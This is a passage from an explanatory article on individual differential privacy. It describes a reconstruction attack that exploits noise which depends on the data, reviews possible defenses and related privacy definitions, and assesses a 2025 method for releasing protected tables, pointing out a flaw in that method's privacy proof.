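The group version of iDP sets the noise according to how much k people together can change the answer. Noise then appears at up to 2k thresholds, from c − k to c + k − 1, instead of two. The attacker still needs to find only one edge of this band. If b is the lowest threshold above the band, where the answers become exactly 0, the count is b − k. The attack works whenever the data set has at least 2k records, so protecting groups of ten does not prevent it in a data set of 20 or more people.

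**Always adding noise.** The controller could add 1 to every local sensitivity, so that no answer is ever exact. The noise for the threshold queries would then have scale 1/ε or 2/ε, and the attacker would have to tell which. To do so, the attacker asks the same question m times at ε/m each and measures how widely the answers spread. After rescaling, their variance should be about 2 for the smaller noise and about 8 for the larger, so 5 is a natural dividing line. Protivash and colleagues simulated this two million times for each of three values of m. The attacker identified the noise correctly in 80.3% of cases with 10 repeats, in 98.8% with 100 and in all of them with 1,000. (The preprint prints the decision rule the wrong way round. A variance above 5 means that the local sensitivity is 1.)

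This defense makes the attack more laborious. With 1,000 repeats per query, recovering the bank data would take more than five billion queries, and Protivash and colleagues did not run that version. But the defense does not raise the recorded ε. The larger noise always has twice the scale of the smaller, so the attacker can divide the budget into ever smaller shares without making the two noise levels harder to distinguish.

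Smooth sensitivity prevents this. It differs between neighboring datasets by a factor of at most exp(β), and β must shrink with ε. If an attacker asks more questions, each at a smaller ε, the noise levels for neighboring datasets are therefore closer together.

Even an ordinary query such as the median can leak data this way. For the incomes 5, 8, 15, 16 and 17, the median has a local sensitivity of 7. If the person who earns 5 earned 100 instead, the local sensitivity would be 1. An attacker who knows the other four incomes and wants to decide between 5 and 100 can ask for the median ten times. The noise is seven times as large if the income is 5, which is enough to pick the right income more than 99% of the time. Plain counts don't leak this way because iDP gives them the same noise as DP on every data set. iDP can add less noise than DP only where the local sensitivity is below the global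 one, which means that the noise level varies with the data.

### Whether a different mechanism could fix the problem

All these defenses keep the definition of iDP and change how the controller produces the answers. Protivash and colleagues also asked whether the definition itself allows leaks. They studied a class of definitions, which they call empirical neighbors, where the pairs of data sets to protect depend on the actual data. With such a definition, it matters what the controller may consider when choosing a mechanism, and the 2017 paper sets no rule about this.

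The most likely reading is that the controller may use the list of protected pairs, since the mechanism has to satisfy the bounds for exactly those pairs. In iDP, every pair on the list contains the actual data set, so anyone who sees the list can work out the data. A controller who holds the five incomes could then choose a mechanism that prints "5, 8, 15, 16, 17" whatever the data are. This output has probability one on the actual data set and on each of its neighbors, so the mechanism satisfies iDP at every ε, including zero, even though it publishes all five incomes.

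At the other extreme, the controller must choose the mechanism before seeing the data. The mechanism must then satisfy the bounds for every possible data set, which means protecting every pair of neighbors, so the requirement is the same as DP.

The printing mechanism shows that the inequality in the definition of iDP cannot by itself separate safe mechanisms from unsafe ones. Every DP mechanism also satisfies the inequality, so satisfying it does not make a mechanism unsafe. Any real protection has to come from a further rule about what the controller may look at. Soria-Comas and colleagues never suggested anything like the printing mechanism, and no sensible controller would use it.

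A rule for setting the noise level can lie between the two extremes. Many DP systems use the exact number of records, and the Census Bureau published exact state populations from the 2020 census. Using such exact information is acceptable if the controller is willing to publish it anyway. Local sensitivity doesn't meet that standard because it can depend on a single person's record.

### What the attack requires

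To recover a whole table, the attacker must be able to choose the queries, ask a great many of them and use very little ε on each. A real controller could refuse to allow this. With a minimum ε of 0.01 per query and a total budget of 1, the attacker would get only 100 answers, though noise of scale 100 is still easy to recognize. A hundred answers are far too few to recover the bank data, but they are enough to check whether 50 people are in it, at two queries each, or to find about three account balances.

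A controller could also store each answer and return the same one if the query is repeated, which would block the attacks that rely on repetition. But the attacker could change the query slightly, for instance by moving the end of an income range by a fraction of a cent. Protivash and colleagues did not test limits of this kind.

They also did not test a controller who publishes a protected version of the whole data set once and answers no queries, as in *Conciliating Privacy and Utility in Data Releases*. An attacker then cannot vary thresholds or repeat queries. The same is true if the controller publishes only a fixed list of statistics, but such a list could still allow the simpler attack on the five yes-or-no answers, which needs only one median and knowledge of the other four records.

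## Reception, later use and the authors' 2025 extension

In the 2017 paper, Soria-Comas and colleagues thanked Frank McSherry and Daniel Kifer for their comments on iDP. Both were prominent DP researchers, and Kifer had co-written the two axioms that the paper uses as a test. The acknowledgment doesn't include either researcher's opinion of the idea, so it isn't an endorsement. Kifer's later view is clear from the reconstruction attack, which Kifer co-wrote with four others five years later.

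### The survey of definitions

iDP had a lot of company. Desfontaines and Pejó (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of definitions derived from DP, sorted them by which aspect of DP they change, such as what counts as a neighbor or how much the attacker knows. By the 2022 version, Desfontaines and Pejó had counted about 225 of them.

Desfontaines uses the same scheme in a PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, and places iDP among the definitions that change what counts as a neighbor, in a small group that limits the scope of the guarantee. Desfontaines notes that other researchers had proposed an equivalent definition under the name "conditioned DP", and also warns that definitions limited to one data set or one user give "few formal guarantees" and do not seem to be in practical use.

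Protivash and colleagues complain that the survey, though written by experts, missed the weakness that they exploit. It was easy to miss because Desfontaines and Pejó check definitions for the two axioms and composition, and iDP satisfies all three. They describe the axioms as consistency checks, which can reveal a flaw in a definition but can't show that it protects anyone.

Their introduction explains the underlying problem but doesn't connect it to iDP. Before DP, researchers defined anonymity as a property of the released data. Under k-anonymity, for example, each combination of identifying details must occur at least k times. Such a rule doesn't restrict how the controller produces the data, and that process can leak any amount of information. DP instead constrains the process. iDP does too, but lets the controller choose the process after looking at the data.

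### The dispute over the US census

Noise based on local sensitivity found some support outside computer science. In 2022 V. Joseph Hotz and colleagues, most of them economists, called in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* for the Census Bureau to stop using DP. According to Protivash and colleagues, an appendix to that article said that the kind of noise iDP allows "may be sensible", as long as the bureau does not publish the local sensitivity. However, keeping the local sensitivity secret does not stop the attack. Hotz and colleagues worried more that even this noise might leave the data too inaccurate.

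Kifer was a party to this dispute because he had helped design the DP system for the 2020 census. He also co-wrote *Reply to Muralidhar et al., Kenny et al., and Hotz et al* (2024) with Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, in which they answered a later round of criticism, thanked the critics and credited outside researchers with notable improvements to the census system. Kifer's involvement is a reason to check the attack carefully. Anyone can do so, since the bank data are public and Protivash and colleagues published their code.

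Economists had already used a related kind of noise in the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates social mobility for small areas of the United States. They scaled the noise to the largest change that one person could cause in any area in the data, and they claimed no formal guarantee. Because they took the maximum over all areas, the noise in most places reveals little about residents, though it still depends on the records in the most sensitive area.

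### Bootstrap differential privacy

Christine O'Keefe and Anne-Sophie Charest proposed a similar definition, bootstrap differential privacy, in 2019. Its guarantee covers every pair of neighboring data sets that contain only records from the actual data set, which may be repeated or left out. For the incomes 5, 8, 15, 16 and 17, one such pair is {5, 5, 5, 17, 17} and {5, 5, 17, 17, 17}. The median changes from 5 to 17 between them, the largest change for any such pair. At ε = 1 the noise therefore has scale 12, compared with 7 under iDP and 100 under DP with global sensitivity.

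Data sets with the same distinct records have the same protected pairs, so a controller can give them all the same noise. The noise level then reveals which records occur but not how often. O'Keefe and Charest knew that their definition allowed this leak. Protivash and colleagues showed that the Laplace mechanism they preferred causes it. The attacker asks, at a tiny ε, whether any record meets some condition:

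- An exact 0 means that no record does.
- An exact 1 means that every record does.
- A noisy answer means that some records do and others don't.

The attacker can find every distinct record by narrowing the condition. If no two people have the same record, as with the five incomes, the attacker can recover the whole data set this way.

### Measuring the loss after choosing the mechanism

Several researchers also compare the actual data set only with its neighbors, but they do so to calculate the privacy loss on that data set from a mechanism that already satisfies DP.

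Suppose the controller releases the median of the five incomes with Laplace noise of scale 100, which satisfies DP at ε = 1. One person can move the median by at most 7, so the privacy loss on this particular data set is 7/100, or 0.07. Wang (2017), in *Per-instance Differential Privacy*, used a narrower measure, the loss for one specific person in a fixed data set. The person who earns 5 can move the median by at most 1, for a loss of 0.01. Calculating these losses does not change the mechanism. The noise scale would have been 100 for any five incomes, so an attacker learns nothing from it.

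Publishing the figures can itself leak information, because anyone who sees that the loss is 0.07 can work out that the local sensitivity is 7. In 2021, Rachel Redberg and Yu-Xiang Wang therefore developed a way to release such figures under DP. According to Protivash and colleagues, Charest and Yiwei Hou concluded in 2017 that the loss on the actual data is not a good estimate of a mechanism's ε under DP. In the example, the estimate would be 0.07, while the DP guarantee is 1.

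### Other definitions with similar names

Desfontaines and Pejó found that researchers had sometimes given the same name to different definitions. iDP is most likely to be confused with personalized or individualized privacy, in which each person has their own ε. For example, ε might be 0.1 for a cautious patient and 1 for a less worried patient. Those definitions still cover every pair of neighboring datasets, with ε depending on whose record differs, whereas iDP uses one ε for everybody and covers fewer pairs.

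Boenisch and colleagues (2023) and Kaiser and colleagues work with personal values of ε, a different notion from iDP. The attack that Kaiser and colleagues published in January 2026 is therefore not evidence about iDP.

### A protected copy of the whole data set

When Soria-Comas and colleagues proposed iDP in 2017, they left data releases for future work. Their 2025 paper describes a way to publish a protected copy of a whole table, which analysts can then use as they like.

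Adding noise directly to each value would ruin the table, so the controller first groups similar values and averages them, a step called microaggregation. For each column, the controller sorts the values, divides them into clusters of at least k consecutive values, adds Laplace noise to each cluster's average, and replaces every value in the cluster with the result. Under the composition rules, the columns must split the total ε, but each cluster can use its column's full share.

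The paper compares three ways to set this noise. Suppose the incomes 5, 8, 15, 16 and 17 form one cluster in a column whose values can run from 0 to 100:

| Noise based on | Largest change in the average | Scale at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Global sensitivity | 100/5 | 20 |
| Local sensitivity | (100 − 5)/5 | 19 |
| The cluster's own spread | 17/5 | 3.4 |

Local sensitivity is only slightly lower than global sensitivity here. It can never be less than half of global sensitivity, because any cluster's smallest value is at least half the domain's width below the top of the domain, or its largest value is at least that far above the bottom.

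In the cluster-based method, before averaging, the controller replaces the smallest value in each cluster with the second smallest, and the largest with the second largest. The five incomes become {8, 8, 15, 16, 16}, which add up to 63. If the person who earns 5 earned 100 instead, the cluster would be {8, 15, 16, 17, 100}, and the replacements would turn it into {15, 15, 16, 17, 17}, which adds up to 80. The average changes by 17/5 = 3.4, the most that changing one income can move it. This maximum change no longer depends on the top of the domain, which helps with incomes and other values that have no natural maximum. The 2017 paper used the same idea when it replaced the maximum with the second-largest value.

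### Accuracy of the released data

Soria-Comas and colleagues tested the methods on 1,080 records with income and tax columns from a 1995 US census survey and on the chemical properties of 4,898 white wines. They set ε to 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and averaged ten runs for each setting.

They first measured the squared distance between original and protected records. Laplace noise without microaggregation made the data nearly random at every ε. Microaggregation with global sensitivity did better, and local sensitivity improved on it only slightly, as the limit of one half would suggest. The cluster-based method reduced the error by several orders of magnitude. At ε = 0.01 it did about as well as the other two microaggregation methods at ε = 1 with large clusters. It did best with small clusters of 5 to 15 people, because averaging over larger clusters adds more error than it removes by reducing the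 noise.

The second test was classification. The authors trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on protected records and tested it on original ones. For the census data, it had to predict whether a person earned more than 30,000. They scored it with the F-measure, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. The table gives the best census results relative to training on the original data:

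| ε | Local sensitivity | Cluster-based |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5% worse | equal |
| 0.1 | about 10% worse | 3% worse |
| 0.01 | about 20% worse | 10% worse |

For the wines, the task was to recognize those with a quality score above 6. At ε = 0.1 and 1, classifiers trained on data from the cluster-based method did as well as those trained on the original data, and slightly better for some cluster sizes. The authors suggest that a little noise in the training data can help a classifier.

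These are good results for such small values of ε. However, the classification test includes no DP method, so the claim that iDP does much better than DP at machine learning relies on a comparison with other published work. Both tests measure only accuracy, and the authors ran no attack on the released data to see how well the method protects people.

### Privacy of the released data

Soria-Comas and colleagues repeat that iDP gives individuals the same protection as DP. The published paper's 32 references do not include the reconstruction attack, although it appeared more than a year before they posted a preprint in December 2023. The attack would not work unchanged against a single release. They also argue that the released data must protect people at least as well as microaggregation alone, which hides each person in a group.

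The proof for the cluster-based method assumes that the clusters stay the same when one person's record changes. But the controller forms them by sorting the data, so a different record can produce different clusters. For example, a column might have 1,080 evenly spaced values in clusters of ten. If the person with the lowest value had the highest instead, each of the 108 clusters would lose its lowest member and gain a higher one. Every cluster's average would move by exactly the amount that the proof allows for one cluster, so the privacy loss for that column would be 108 times the recorded ε, or 1.08 instead of 0.01.

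The controller would need 108 times as much noise to bring the loss back to 0.01. Microaggregation with global sensitivity adds about that much if the values span the whole domain, so in this example the method's entire advantage comes from holding the clusters fixed.

The clusters also reveal information about incomes directly. The controller adds the same random number to every average in a cluster, so its members have identical values in the released column. An attacker who knows which row belongs to whom, and knows every income except the target's, can see who shares the target's released value. Since clusters consist of consecutive incomes, the target's true income must lie between the nearest known incomes in the clusters below and above, which can be a narrow range if the clusters are small. A smaller ε makes the released value less accurate, but it does not hide who shares it, except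 where the controller cuts off noisy values at the ends of the domain.

iDP permits this for the same reason that it permits a mechanism that prints the data: the controller may fit the clusters to the actual data set and keep them for its neighbors. DP does not permit it, because changing one record can change who shares a value. The microaggregation method that the paper labels as DP publishes its clusters in the same way, so it does not satisfy DP either when the rows can be matched to people.

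The authors plan to try clustering whole records instead of one column at a time. Everyone in a cluster would then have the same released record. The authors expect this could guarantee at least k-anonymity at any ε, though probably with a greater loss of detail.
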